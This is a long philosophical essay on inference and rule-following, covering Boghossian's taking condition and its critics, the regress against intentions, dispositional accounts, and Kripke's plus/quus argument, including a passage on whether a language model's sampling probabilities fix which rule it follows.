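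Valaris keeps the taking condition but gives up rules. A rule of reasoning is about beliefs and what they permit, while the thoughts of someone reasoning about the weather are about the weather. If the thinker's grasp of the rule doesn't affect those thoughts, the thinker isn't following it, and if it does, it is hard to see how except through more reasoning. Adding a feeling of correctness, as the philosopher John Broome proposes, does not obviously help. Valaris imagines a hypnotist who makes someone believe that they hear trumpets whenever they believe that it is raining, and then separately makes this transition seem right to them. The person now has both dispositions but is still not reasoning.

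In Valaris's own account, understanding a statement means knowing which possibilities would make it true, and believing it means ruling out the others. For example, Alma is playing poker and believes that she has the ace of hearts, but she has not thought about whether Beth has four aces. When she considers it, she sees that both cannot be true. She has already ruled out every possibility in which she lacks the ace of hearts, so she now believes that Beth does not have four aces. Taking her card to support the conclusion and drawing the conclusion were the same act, so there is no step between them at which a regress could start.

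This is ingenious, but it gives up part of what Boghossian wanted, because if taking the premises to support the conclusion is the same event as drawing the conclusion, the taking can't also cause the thinker to draw it. And a blow to the head could presumably make a man stop treating some possibility as open. Valaris would say that Alma exercises a skill, like recognising Barack Obama in a crowd, rather than merely reacting. Then the skill distinguishes her from the injured man, and we need to know what makes a response skilled.

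### Inferring without taking

McHugh and Way separate the taking condition from three weaker claims about a person who infers Q from P:

- Consequence: the person takes P to support Q, perhaps only as a result of making the inference.
- Commitment: the person is committed to P's supporting Q, whether or not they have any view about it.
- Negative: the person does not take P not to support Q.

They accept a version of the commitment claim, leave the negative claim open, and reject the other two. They also distinguish taking from treating. A man who walks onto a frozen pond treats the ice as thick enough to hold him, but he may never have thought about its thickness. Likewise, someone who infers treats the premises as supporting the conclusion, in the sense that the inference would be appropriate only if they did. *Carroll's Regress Times Three* similarly proposes that a person who infers commits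 to the premises' supporting the conclusion without claiming that they do.

Several of Boghossian's arguments look weaker after this. He argues that nobody can infer Fermat's theorem directly from the axioms because nobody can directly take the axioms to support it. McHugh and Way ask why nobody can directly take the axioms to support it. Perhaps there are limits to how irrational people can be, but such limits could prevent the inference directly, without taking playing any part. They agree that the mathematician and the scientist may think differently about their premises, but it doesn't follow that everyone who infers has a view on the matter. A woman who finds that her keys are not in her jacket and concludes that they are in her bag need not have decided whether her reasons guarantee this or only make it likely.

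The example of the depressed man is no better as evidence for the condition. Boghossian concedes in a footnote that taking does not solve the problem of deviant causal chains, since the taking must itself cause the conclusion in the right way. Smithies builds a counterexample on this point. Suppose the depressed man mistakenly takes his having fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and by mere association this makes him believe that he is the King of Spain. That is not an inference, and it still would not be one if the same process happened to produce the belief that the world is full of suffering, even though he would have taken his premise to support that conclusion and come to believe it as a result. Whatever rules out this case could also rule out the original one, in which he does not take his having fun to support anything.

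Boghossian's argument from agency is harder to dismiss. McHugh and Way agree that inferring is something people do with an aim, though they think the aim is to find out what is true. They deny that a person who infers (3) must therefore believe that inferring it is a way of reaching the truth, which would require believing that (1) and (2) support it. Acting on an aim together with a belief about how to achieve it looks like practical reasoning, which involves agency as much as any other reasoning does. If practical reasoning also had to start from an aim and a belief about means, it would require earlier practical reasoning, and so on. McHugh and Way conclude that reasoning must have its aim in some other way. This blocks the argument for taking, but they still need to explain how a person can reason with an aim, which they leave for another occasion.

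### A fact both sides accept

Suppose someone says, "It rained last night, therefore the streets are wet, but that inference is no good." Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, holds that it is either impossible or seriously irrational to infer one claim from another while judging that inference to be bad. He calls this the Inferential Moorean Phenomenon, after G. E. Moore, who noted that it is odd to assert something and add that one doesn't believe it. The claim concerns single steps, since a person can sensibly find every step of a long proof convincing and still suspect that there is a mistake somewhere.

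Hlobil thinks this is why the taking condition is attractive. When we try to imagine someone who infers without taking the premises to support the conclusion, we end up imagining someone who could make the absurd announcement. He prefers to start from the absurdity because it is harder to deny and doesn't depend on what "taking" means. The absurdity is also puzzling. Two beliefs can contradict each other because each has a content that may be true or false. An inference is a transition between beliefs and doesn't seem to have a content of its own, so it is unclear how it can conflict with the judgement that the inference is bad.

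Hlobil argues that existing theories do not solve the puzzle, though he offers no solution of his own. If inferring is following a rule, and rule-following cannot be analysed, we have no explanation of why people cannot sensibly follow a rule of reasoning that they think incorrect. Broome's appeal to a feeling of correctness is too weak, because it is not irrational to reject how things seem. Wright drops the taking condition and describes inferring as accepting a conclusion for the reason that one accepts the premises. He would then have to explain why it is irrational to act for a reason one thinks bad.

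McHugh and Way reply that it is also absurd to say "The streets are wet, but I have no reason to believe it." We can't explain this by supposing that every belief comes with a belief that there is reason for it, because then anyone who believed one thing would have to believe infinitely many. So a mental act can clash with a negative verdict on it even if it does not include a positive one. This parallel shows that Hlobil's phenomenon does not establish the taking condition, but it does not solve his puzzle, because the absurdity about belief needs explaining too. McHugh and Way suggest that in both cases the person goes badly wrong by their own standards. This is plausible, but it presupposes that making an inference commits a person to a standard, and Hlobil wants to know how it does so.

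### Several things called inference

In 2018, Boghossian replied to some of his critics that people use the word "inference" for several things, only some of which interest him. He numbers the human cases by how explicit they are.

| Kind | Example | Explicit thought about support | Counts as inference for Boghossian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Working out a proof, knowing which principle justifies the step | Yes | Yes |
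| 1.75 | The same, without knowing the principle | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5 | Concluding that the streets are wet | No | Yes |
| 1.25 | A child reasoning during hide-and-seek | No, and the child may be incapable of it | Yes |
| Unnumbered | Transitions in animals, the visual system and computers | No | No |

For Boghossian, the notion of inference that matters in the theory of knowledge has three features: the thinker bases belief in the conclusion on the premises, we can assess that belief as resting on good or bad reasons, and we can hold the thinker responsible for reasoning well or badly. He excludes machines because people do not hold them responsible for their reasoning, and at most blame those who design, build or use them. He says openly that he is stipulating this notion. A critic can accept the stipulation and still ask whether everything on his list involves taking.

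The rain example is the difficult case because Boghossian agrees that it involves no explicit thought about support. He answers that the thought is tacit. People who are new to an iPhone follow the instructions for unlocking it step by step. Later they unlock it while thinking about other things, but the instructions still guide them, and they will try to recall the steps if something goes wrong. He thinks a tacit view about what supports what similarly guides someone who concludes that the streets are wet, and that without it one judgement would merely follow another.

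Smithies tests this with an example. You go to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride because rain is forecast, and you wake up knowing that she will. You worked this out in your sleep from what you know about her. According to Smithies, Boghossian discusses a case in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* (2019) where something suddenly strikes a person as true, and treats it as an intuition caused by past experience rather than an inference. Smithies objects that you know she will cancel only because you know how she reacts to rain. If you had just guessed that she hates it, you would not know that she will cancel, however vivid your intuition.

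Smithies also argues that tacit taking undoes Boghossian's answer to the ingress regress. Intuitions stopped that regress because they are conscious impressions that need no justification. A tacit state is not a conscious impression, and it can't be a state of part of the brain, because the thinker must do the taking. Smithies concludes that it must be a standing belief, which does need justification. Boghossian could perhaps answer that the belief began as an intuition and became tacit with practice, like the instructions for the phone. But nobody has had an intuition about every inference they will ever make, so the tacit belief would have to be general, such as that modus ponens is a good form of argument. The thinker would still have to apply it to last night's rain, so this answer works only if the tennis player's intention can guide him without inference.

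Responsibility does not settle the question either. Smithies notes that a toddler can choose chocolate ice cream for the reason that she likes it, although we don't hold toddlers responsible as we do adults. So a person can do something for a reason without being answerable for it. Adults are answerable for ignoring what is in front of their eyes, yet Boghossian does not require them to take visual appearances to support the beliefs they form by sight.

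### What remains to be explained

Without the taking condition, a theory must still explain what makes (1) and (2) the basis of (3), while the belief about Aline merely causes the belief about the shirt. Wright thinks the real problem is to understand what it is to act on certain reasons and no others, and he offers no analysis of this. Smithies suspects that inference cannot be reduced to anything more basic, and points out that Boghossian is in no position to object, since he never analyses what it is to draw a conclusion because of a taking. The theory must also explain why someone who infers (3) is committed to the inference being good, and so can't sensibly condemn it at the same time. The injured man has no such commitment. He could call his step from A and B to Z worthless and still find himself believing Z.

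Finally, people can make inferences about many subjects without learning each inference separately. Someone who can conclude that the streets are wet can also conclude that a certain space-time has no Cauchy surface. Taking (1) and (2) to support (3) would not explain this ability, because it concerns only rain and streets. The only explanation Boghossian can think of is that he came to accept a general rule, which now governs his thoughts on any subject.

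## Answering e-mail by rule: the regress against intentions

If Boghossian is right that people infer by accepting a general rule, we need to know what it is to accept a rule. His example in *Epistemic Rules* is the rule that one should answer any e-mail that calls for an answer as soon as it arrives. Suppose Ana's dentist e-mails to ask whether she is coming on Tuesday, and Ana replies within a minute, as she does with every e-mail that calls for an answer. Her behaviour conforms to the rule, but she may not be following it, because she may reply only to get rid of unread messages, which irritate her.

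The difference matters when Ana leaves a message until the evening. If she follows the rule, she has slipped by her own standards, but if she only has a habit, she has just done something unusual. Boghossian also describes a colleague who accepts the rule on Ana's behalf and programs her brain so that she answers every e-mail at once, like a zombie. Ana then replies because the colleague accepts the rule. For Ana to follow the rule, her own acceptance of it has to be her reason for replying.

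### The intention view

The natural explanation is that Ana has a policy. At some point she formed the intention to answer e-mail at once, and she replies to the dentist because of that intention. According to the intention view, all rule-following works this way. *What Is It to Follow a Rule?* defines it as the view that a person follows a rule if and only if they intend to act in accordance with the rule and then act on that intention. In *Blind Rule-Following*, Boghossian (2012) finds the view in Wright's earlier work and admits that something like it once seemed correct to him too.

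Intentions have the right features. They can be general, so Ana's intention covers messages that nobody has written yet. It also sets a standard that she can fail to meet, and it makes sense of her reply from her own point of view. Boghossian agrees that the view describes the e-mail case well but doubts that it covers every case. People usually know what they intend without investigating, yet they cannot say precisely which moral rules they follow. It is controversial whether they judge actions by consequences, by duties or by some confused mixture of the two.

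A defender of the intention view can answer that some intentions are tacit. Boghossian thinks nobody has explained tacit intentions satisfactorily, though he does not consider the idea hopeless. Even if someone did explain them, his main objection would remain, because a tacit intention is just as general as an explicit one and Ana would still have to apply it to the dentist's message.

### The regress

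The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To follow a rule is to act on a general intention to do what the rule requires.
2. To act on a general intention in a particular case, a person must infer what it requires in that case.
3. To infer is to follow a rule.
4. So every act of following a rule requires another act of following a rule before it.

Ana intends to answer any e-mail that calls for an answer as soon as it arrives. She notices that the dentist's message is such an e-mail and concludes that she should answer it now. This is an inference. Its rule, which we can call the application rule, closely resembles modus ponens: from "If C, do A" and C, conclude "do A".

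In the first round, Ana has to follow the application rule. On the intention view, this means acting on an intention to conclude "do A" whenever she accepts an instruction "If C, do A" and sees that C holds. To act on this intention, she must notice that she accepts such an instruction about e-mail and that an e-mail has arrived. She must then infer that she should conclude "answer the dentist".

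In the second round, she has to follow the application rule again, because her first inference also went from a general instruction and the fact that its condition holds to a conclusion about what to do. Her intention is the same, but she now has to apply it to that inference. She must infer that she should conclude that she should conclude "answer the dentist". This new inference requires a third round, and so on without end, so she never answers the dentist.

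Boghossian allows that people can automate an inference so thoroughly that they seem to answer a message without any thought after receiving it. This does not help Ana, who would have to make infinitely many inferences however quickly she made each one. Wright (2012), in *Replies Part I*, finds the same regress in chess, where a player who follows the rule for castling has to work out from the rule and the state of the board that she may castle now. He points out that every inference in the series has a different conclusion, so none can stand in for the next. Supposing that parts of Ana's brain make the inferences for her does not help either, since a finite number of parts could not finish an infinite series of tasks.

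Wright describes another regress, which starts from Ana's belief that an e-mail has arrived. Suppose that every rational belief comes from following a rule, such as one that permits her to believe what she seems to see. Before she can apply that rule, she needs a rational belief that its condition holds, which requires her to have followed another rule. This regress stops if an experience can trigger the rule directly, as Christopher Peacocke proposes, because nobody needs a reason for having an experience, but the regress of inferences would continue. Swindlehurst, in *Blind Rule-Following and the Regress of Motivations*, reports that Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss use a regress to argue that rules cannot guide all belief formation.

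Carroll's regress adds premises to an argument and shows that a rule of inference is not another premise. Boghossian's regress concerns what it is to follow a rule, so it is not answered by saying that Ana only has to follow the application rule and does not need to believe anything more about it. Two rules are enough to generate the whole series, because each step adds another occasion on which she has to follow one of them. Boghossian takes Carroll's puzzle to concern what justifies rules like modus ponens, whereas his own arises for bad rules too. For example, a person might argue, "If it rained, the streets are wet. The streets are wet. So it rained." This is a fallacy, but on the intention view nobody could even follow the rule behind it.

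One could conclude that nobody ever follows a rule. Boghossian finds this position unstable, because anyone who reaches it by this argument relies on several deductive inferences, and he thinks deductive inference essentially involves general rules. The alternative is to give up one of the premises.

### Inference without rule-following

Wright thinks the premise we can most plausibly give up is that inferring is always following a rule. To argue for this, he considers a system that registers both a general instruction and the fact that the instruction's condition holds, and then moves into a state that registers what to do. Suppose this movement is rational only if the system made it because a further state registered that it should. Then the system must have reached that further state by an earlier rational movement, which would need yet another state, and so on. So in any rational system,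 some movements must simply fit a rational pattern, without anything in the system registering that they do. Wright calls this "brute rationality".

Wright explains how a principle could govern such movements without anyone following it. A woman wants a beer, believes there is some in the fridge, and heads for the kitchen. She complies with a principle that is roughly "Unless there is an overriding reason not to, do what you believe will satisfy your desires." Her desire and her belief explain her action completely, without our adding that she accepts the principle. If she were free to act but consistently failed to comply with it, we would have no basis for attributing those beliefs and desires to her. Complying with the principle is part of what it takes to have beliefs and desires at all.

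On Wright's view, the simplest rules of inference have the same status. When Luke sees the bicycle by the tree and concludes that Drew is hiding elsewhere, he conforms to modus tollens, the rule that one may infer "not *p*" from "if *p*, then *q*" and "not *q*". His beliefs about Drew and the bicycle fully explain his conclusion, so he needs no conscious or unconscious attitude to modus tollens.

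This stops the regress, but Wright acknowledges a problem with it. Children and some adults are inclined to reason, "If it rained, the streets are wet. It didn't rain. So the streets aren't wet." This pattern is invalid, so conforming to it can hardly be a condition of having beliefs. Wright leaves open what then makes it an inference rather than one thought prompting another. His solution also means that the student who concludes that the streets are wet may not be following modus ponens.

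### Following a rule blindly

Defenders of the idea that inference is rule-following can instead deny that accepting a rule always requires a state that represents it. Boghossian finds this thought in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. Wittgenstein imagines a rule whose meaning already settles what to do in every future case, asks how this would help, and ends with "I obey the rule blindly." On Boghossian's reading, the problem is how a general content can guide anyone, even when its meaning is definite. If applying a rule always took an inference, nobody could apply one, so at the most basic level people must follow rules without consulting any representation of them.

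Boghossian thinks this leaves only dispositions. To accept modus ponens would be, roughly, to be disposed to conclude *q* whenever one believes *p* and "if *p*, then *q*". A thinker would not need to infer that the disposition applies to the case at hand, just as a glass does not need to infer that it should break when struck. Boghossian endorses Kripke's well-known objections to such accounts and adds one of his own. If Ana follows modus ponens, he argues, her acceptance of the rule explains both why she is disposed to draw such conclusions and why she draws them. Nothing can explain itself, so accepting the rule cannot be the same as having the disposition.

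A defender of dispositions doesn't have to grant that a separate state of acceptance explains the disposition. Perhaps the disposition explains Ana's individual inferences as fragility explains why a glass broke, and something about her brain or upbringing explains the disposition. But it is harder to see how the disposition could make her conclusion reasonable from her own point of view. The man with the head injury is also disposed to draw his conclusion, but this gives him no reason to draw it.

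Paul Horwich accepts much of this consequence. As Wright describes his view, most of what we call following rules in thought and language is regular behaviour, which conforms to laws as the movements of stones conform to the law of gravitation. It counts as correct or incorrect because people have a practice of assessing, withdrawing and apologising for what they do. Wright objects that stones carry no information about gravitation, so if following a rule requires accepting it, Horwich describes regularity rather than rule-following.

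Wright also sees the attraction of a purely dispositional account of rational belief. Some rational steps in thought must happen without any representation of a rule, so it is an open question how many do. A tennis player can choose shots skilfully whatever processing produces the choices, and perhaps the same is true of judging rationally.

Wright dislikes the word "blind" for his own view. He thinks that following a rule requires registering it in some way, so a person could follow a rule blindly only if some part of them registered it. Basic inferences, on his account, involve no such registration. Boghossian also moved away from the term, and in 2018 he preferred his account of inference as a goal-directed action to his earlier work on "blind inference".

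### A disposition and a sense of being right

Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, thinks a more complex disposition can explain rule-following better. On his account, you follow a rule when you act on a disposition both to do something and for doing it to seem right to you. If someone asks you to pick a number at random, your state of mind may dispose you to pick 125, but that number won't seem right in the way it would if you were adding 68 and 57.

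For Broome, seeming right is always relative to a rule. If you infer "Either it is raining or it is not" from the premises about the wet streets, this may seem right as a case of inferring something that is true whatever happens, but not as a case of modus ponens. Broome does not take seeming right to be a feeling. He compares it to the way a journey can seem normal without any particular experience.

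Broome does require you to be open to correction. When someone asks for nine sixes, you may answer "54" and then check by subtracting 6 from 60. Even if you never check, you have to be disposed to stop regarding the answer as right if a check gave a different result. With a number picked at random, there is nothing to check. This requirement lets Broome distinguish an answer that seems right from one that is right relative to your rule. He tentatively suggests that an answer is right relative to your rule if it would generally still seem right after several checks.

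Broome's account applies even to rules that people see no reason to follow. An adult who avoids stepping on the lines in the pavement may find the game silly and still regard stepping on a line as wrong by its rule. So a person can make mistakes by a standard without believing it matters. The account also fits bad reasoning, which can seem right to the reasoner and pass their own checks.

*What Reasoning Might Be* objects that the way things seem to someone cannot be rational or irrational, and that Broome would therefore struggle to explain what is wrong with Tom's reasoning about the spots on Bob's face. Broome could reply that he only means to distinguish reasoning from mere causation, and that bad reasoning is still reasoning.

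Boghossian also worries about conclusions that just come to a person, perhaps with a feeling that they are right. He thinks a fully rational person would ask whether to endorse such a conclusion, and would settle the question by reasoning with "no blind spots in it". This is sensible advice about hunches, but it cannot apply to every inference, because checking a conclusion also takes inferences.

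A more serious difficulty is that an act must seem right relative to a particular rule, so the thinker needs a way to pick out that rule. If Ana did this by representing the rule and inferring that her act falls under it, the regress would return. Broome answers that choosing a rule is choosing a disposition, much as people choose to run rather than walk without planning each movement of their limbs. That may be true of running, but people already know how to run. Broome still has to explain how a person identifies a disposition as the one for modus ponens without relying on a grasp of the rule.

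### Rule-following as a basic capacity

Boghossian's own solution is to deny that applying a general intention or rule takes an inference. He credits the idea to a conversation with the philosopher Tyler Burge. The e-mail rule would then be Ana's reason for answering the dentist, with no reasoning in between, and her ability to act on the rule would be a basic capacity that we cannot analyse. In 2008 Boghossian was not sure that this made sense, but by *What is inference?* he was firmly inclined to accept it, because he saw no way to give up either reasoning or rules.

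Wright considers this solution "too difficult". The chess player has to apply a general rule to the position in front of her, and Wright asks what she could be doing if she is not inferring that the rule permits her to castle. Whatever we call the process, it would have to be something that a rational thinker does without following a further rule. Wright argues that once we allow such processes, we have no good reason to deny that inference is one of them. Boghossian later tries to make direct application look ordinary with the example of a tennis player whose general intention guides his strokes. If the example works, the intention view escapes the regress, but it works only if the player acts on his intention without inferring anything.

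Treating the capacity as basic also makes it hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world. Boghossian suggests that reasoning may be as much of a problem for naturalism as consciousness is, because it is hard to see what natural process inference could be.

### Systems without intentions

The intention view rules out rule-following by anything that has no intentions. The alternatives do not, although they ask for different things.

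Wright's account requires a system to accept some claims because it accepts others. He holds that a child or a smart dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason, and his account does not require an intention to follow any rule of inference. A system without intentions could therefore make basic inferences if it had beliefs or something like them, but making them would not amount to following rules. Almost anything can show the regularities Horwich describes, but far fewer things can assess and withdraw claims; a printed table, for example, cannot withdraw a misprint.

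Broome writes that the attitude of seeming right "either consists in, or is manifested by, a complex disposition", and he leaves open which. Suppose a program computes every sum by two methods and withdraws its first answer if the results differ. If the attitude consists in such dispositions, the program has a crude version of part of it, but if they are only signs of the attitude, the program could have them and still not regard any answer as right.

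Boghossian's primitivism gives us no test. He excludes calculators because they do not act for reasons, but that does not follow from his claim that the capacity is unanalysable. With the dispositional accounts we at least know what to look for, but they work only if a system's dispositions settle which rule it is following, and Kripke argued that even a person's dispositions cannot do that.

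## Plus or quus: whether dispositions fix a rule

Suppose Ana has never worked out a sum in which either number was 57 or more. Everyone has some limit of this kind, because nobody has time to add more than finitely many numbers, and 57 just keeps the example small. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He has no quarrel with her arithmetic. He suggests that whenever she used the word "plus" before today she meant a different function, *quus*, which Kripke defined in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*:

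- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57.
- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Plus and quus give the same result for every sum Ana has ever done. If she meant quus by "plus", and wants to keep using the word the same way, she should answer 5.

Kripke admits that the suggestion is "absolutely wild". But if it is false, something must make it false, and the sceptic asks Ana what that is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two senses in which 125 is correct. The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. He doubts that it is the right answer to Ana's question, as it would be if she used "plus" to mean addition. He lets her remember perfectly everything she ever did or thought, and she may cite any fact about her behaviour or her mind. The fact she cites must make it the case that she meant addition and not quus. It must also show that she was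 justified in answering 125 and did not take "an unjustified leap in the dark".

The sceptic asks what Ana meant in the past because the two of them can't talk at all unless their words have a settled present meaning. But if nothing settled what she meant yesterday, the same is true of what she means today.

Rules of inference are open to the same doubt. One rule agrees with modus ponens when the premises contain fewer than a million words, and otherwise prescribes the conclusion "The streets are wet". Every inference the student has ever made conforms to this rule too.

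### Past answers, instructions and images

Ana's past answers fit both plus and quus, so they don't settle which one she meant. She might say that she intended to keep applying the same function as before. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's reply: she had given herself only a finite number of examples, and "who is to say what function this was?"

Ana might instead appeal to a general instruction. She never told herself that 68 + 57 is 125, but she did learn to add any two numbers by counting out a heap of marbles for each, pushing the heaps together and counting them all. The sceptic answers that by "count" she may have meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless it came from joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. If Ana explains "count" in other words, the sceptic can reinterpret those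 too. Appealing to column addition doesn't help, because she has only carried digits in small sums, and "carry" might also mean something strange for large ones.

Wittgenstein had made the general point in sections 198 to 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*. As *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises it, people can interpret any interpretation in different ways, so correct rule-following cannot finally rest on interpretation alone. If it did, any action would agree with the rule on one interpretation and conflict with it on another, and there would be no difference between agreeing with a rule and breaking it.

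This problem is more basic than Boghossian's regress about e-mail, in which he assumed that Ana's rule had a definite content. Kripke's sceptic asks what gives the rule that content. Saying that she intended to add would not help Ana, because the sceptic would ask what made it an intention to add rather than to quadd.

Philosophers disagree about what Wittgenstein wanted to prove. Kripke treats the paradox as the central problem of the *Investigations*. John McDowell thinks Wittgenstein was exposing the paradox's mistaken assumption that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before it can separate correct actions from incorrect ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a plainer question remains after this kind of diagnosis. Even if Ana understands "plus" without interpreting it, we can still ask what makes 125 the correct answer for her.

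Mental images fail for a similar reason. A picture of a green patch may come to mind when Ana uses the word "green", but the picture fits "grue" things as well as it fits green ones, where something is grue if it is green before a certain date and blue from then on. A special feeling each time she meant addition would not help either, because it would not determine what she should answer to 68 + 57.

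The sceptic's doubt is different from the problem of induction, which is usually traced to David Hume: the sun has risen every day so far, but that does not guarantee that it will rise tomorrow. Someone who could see the whole future would know about tomorrow's sunrise, but a complete film of Ana's life would only show her saying "125", and would leave open whether that was the right thing to say by her own rule. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, also distinguish the two, on the ground that Kripke's argument is specifically about the idea that a word's use fixes its meaning. Most commentators take the sceptic to be asking what the facts are, not how anyone knows them, although Hannah Ginsborg has defended a reading on which he is asking about knowledge.

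### Three objections to dispositions

Dispositions look more promising, because before anyone asked her, Ana was disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, whereas someone who meant quus would presumably have been disposed to answer 5. On the simplest dispositional view, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to answer with the sum. Kripke raises three objections.

First, dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Ana would die before she finished reading them, so she is not disposed to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. Ana's dispositions then fit both functions, just as her past answers did.

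Second, people have dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, he adds 9 and 9, writes down the 8, adds 1 and 1, and gets 28. We want to say that he means addition and has made a mistake. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he means some other function whose value here is 28, and his answer is correct. We can call it an error only if we have already decided that he means addition, which is what we were supposed to work out from his dispositions.

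Third, a disposition concerns what Ana would say, but Jackman explains that for Kripke the issue is what she should say. If she meant addition by "plus" and wants to keep to that meaning, she should answer 125, even if tiredness or a faulty memory disposes her to answer something else. Kripke thought almost all the other objections came down to this one.

The third objection is the most disputed. All sides accept that "green" applies correctly to some things and incorrectly to others, but a number of philosophers, including Boghossian in his later work, deny that this alone puts anyone under an obligation. If they are right, a theory of meaning does not have to explain such an obligation. The other two objections do not depend on obligations. They are meant to show that dispositions fail to pick out addition at all.

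A language model's dispositions are finite too, because it can only process prompts up to a certain length. It has no disposition to add two numbers that are too long to fit in a prompt.

### An answer with a probability of 0.97

The objection about error is stronger when the disposition is statistical. Suppose a system given "68 + 57 =" answers 125 with a probability of 0.97 and otherwise answers something else. Are the other answers errors, or are they part of the rule the system follows?

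| Candidate rule | Share of answers that break it |
|---|---|
| Give the sum. | 3 per cent |
| Give the sum 97 per cent of the time, at random, and otherwise something else. | None |
| Give the result of quus. | At least 97 per cent |

People do follow rules like the one in the middle row, though it looks contrived. A customs officer with orders to open 3 per cent of suitcases at random makes no mistake when she opens one. The system's probabilities are the same whichever rule we choose, so the numbers 0.97 and 0.03 alone don't show that the more likely output is correct and the less likely one is a mistake.

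The system's disposition does not force us to adopt the obvious rule, which is to give the most likely answer, even though this rule yields 125, as we would like. The officer is most likely to leave a suitcase shut, but opening one is not an error. Suppose that, when asked for 19 + 19, the system answers 28 with a probability of 0.6 and 38 with a probability of 0.4. If the most likely answer defines the rule, the system makes a mistake whenever it outputs 38. If we say instead that the system usually gets this sum wrong, we are judging it by addition. We bring both standards to the probabilities and have to choose between them.

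Even the figure of 0.97 depends partly on whoever runs the system. The software that selects a language model's tokens usually has a setting called temperature. At temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that each answer is a single token and that one wrong answer, 115, has the remaining 3 per cent. At a temperature of 2, the probability of 125 falls to about 0.85, and at 0.5 it rises to about 0.999. If we count answers other than 125 as errors, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes the system err about 150 times as often, with no change to its weights. It would be strange if this also changed which rule the system follows.

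Barman and colleagues compare a model's probabilities with a disposition, since both cover cases that have never come up. Their sceptic asks why anyone should assume that the pattern in the training text continues beyond it. This worry is fair, but it is close to the problem of induction, because it concerns what the model will do in new cases. In the 68 + 57 example, by contrast, we know exactly what the system will do and how often, and we still can't tell from those probabilities which rule it is following.

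### Improving the disposition

Defenders of dispositions often reply that the simple view needs ideal conditions. Ana would add the enormous numbers correctly if she lived long enough and had enough memory. Kripke answers that we have no idea what would happen if someone stuffed her brain with extra matter. She might go mad, or start answering by a rule like quus. We could instead stipulate that she gets whatever she needs to carry out her intentions about large numbers. Then she will give the sum if she intends to add, but that makes the account circular, because the sceptic wanted to know what makes that her intention.

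Simon Blackburn points out that ordinary dispositions also have infinite reach, and this troubles nobody. A fragile glass would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone could get it there. Boghossian replies that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same kind of glass. Ana, by contrast, might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that does not show that she now has the ability to become world champion. The same reply applies to a language model, because we can say what it would do with numbers too long for its prompt only by imagining a different model.

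To allow for error, Jared Warren proposes that someone means addition if, in normal situations, they are stably disposed to answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with their thinking. The disposition is stable if the ratio of non-sums to sums among their answers tends towards zero as the number of questions grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Ana could satisfy this description while meaning some function like quus and getting it wrong nearly every time. It suggests that Warren could exclude all such functions only by including in his definition of a normal situation that she means addition.

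Warren could answer that he doesn't need to exclude this possibility, because on his theory it does not exist. If meaning addition just is having the stable disposition, nobody can have the disposition and mean quus. The objection assumes that someone could have the disposition without meaning addition, which a reductive theory denies. Smith is harder for Warren to explain, because he still answers 28 when he is sober and rested. Warren must say that Smith does not mean addition, however sincerely Smith accepts correction.

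The system that answers 125 with a probability of 0.97 does not meet Warren's condition either. If its answers are independent of one another, the ratio of other answers to sums settles at about 3 per cent (0.03/0.97). Taking the majority answer from three runs would give 125 with a probability of about 0.997, and with more runs the probability would approach 1, so the combined system could come as close to stable addition as anyone liked. But whoever chose to count votes would already have decided that the minority answers were noise.

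Jackman thinks Kripke's objections apply only to theories that tie each meaning to a single disposition, and that a theory based on all of a person's dispositions together can survive them. Smith answers 28, but he may also be disposed to count two heaps of 19 marbles, get 38 and cross out what he wrote. His dispositions as a whole then favour addition. This is an improvement, and it fits Broome's suggestion that a rule-follower is open to correction. It also requires a principle for weighing dispositions against each other, because Smith could equally well keep his 28 and conclude that he had miscounted the marbles. We would call that stubbornness, but to justify this we need a reason to treat the count as a check on the written sum rather than the reverse.

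### Natural rules and primitive oughts

David Lewis looked for the missing standard outside the speaker. On his view, some properties and functions are more natural than others, in that their instances really resemble each other, and words refer to the most natural candidates that fit how people use them. Quus, unlike addition, works differently for large numbers than for small ones, which makes it "worse by a disjunction" and so less eligible to be what Ana means. This would also settle the case of the statistical system, since "give the sum" is presumably more natural than a rule that requires 3 per cent of answers to be wrong.

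Boghossian objects that he can see no notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another difficulty is that Ana does not compare hypotheses to work out what she means. She knows immediately that 125 fits her use of "plus", and it is hard to see how she could know this if it depended on the objective structure of reality. James Shaw avoids some of Lewis's metaphysics by appealing to everyday notions of regularity and uniformity. On his account, Ana means addition because it continues her "clearly good" applications of the word in the most uniform way. But to apply this to the statistical system, we first have to say which of its answers are the good ones. Answers of 125 will seem good to anyone who can add, but that judgement relies on our grasp of addition.

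For Ginsborg, the standard again comes from the speaker. She thinks that to mean something by a word is to be disposed to use it in certain ways and to take those uses to be appropriate. A child who has heard "2, 4, 6, 8" says "10" and takes this to be how one ought to go on, without first grasping the rule "add 2". For Ginsborg this sense of appropriateness is primitive, meaning it does not derive from any rule. Her account therefore avoids Broome's problem of explaining how a thinker picks out the rule by which an answer seems right.

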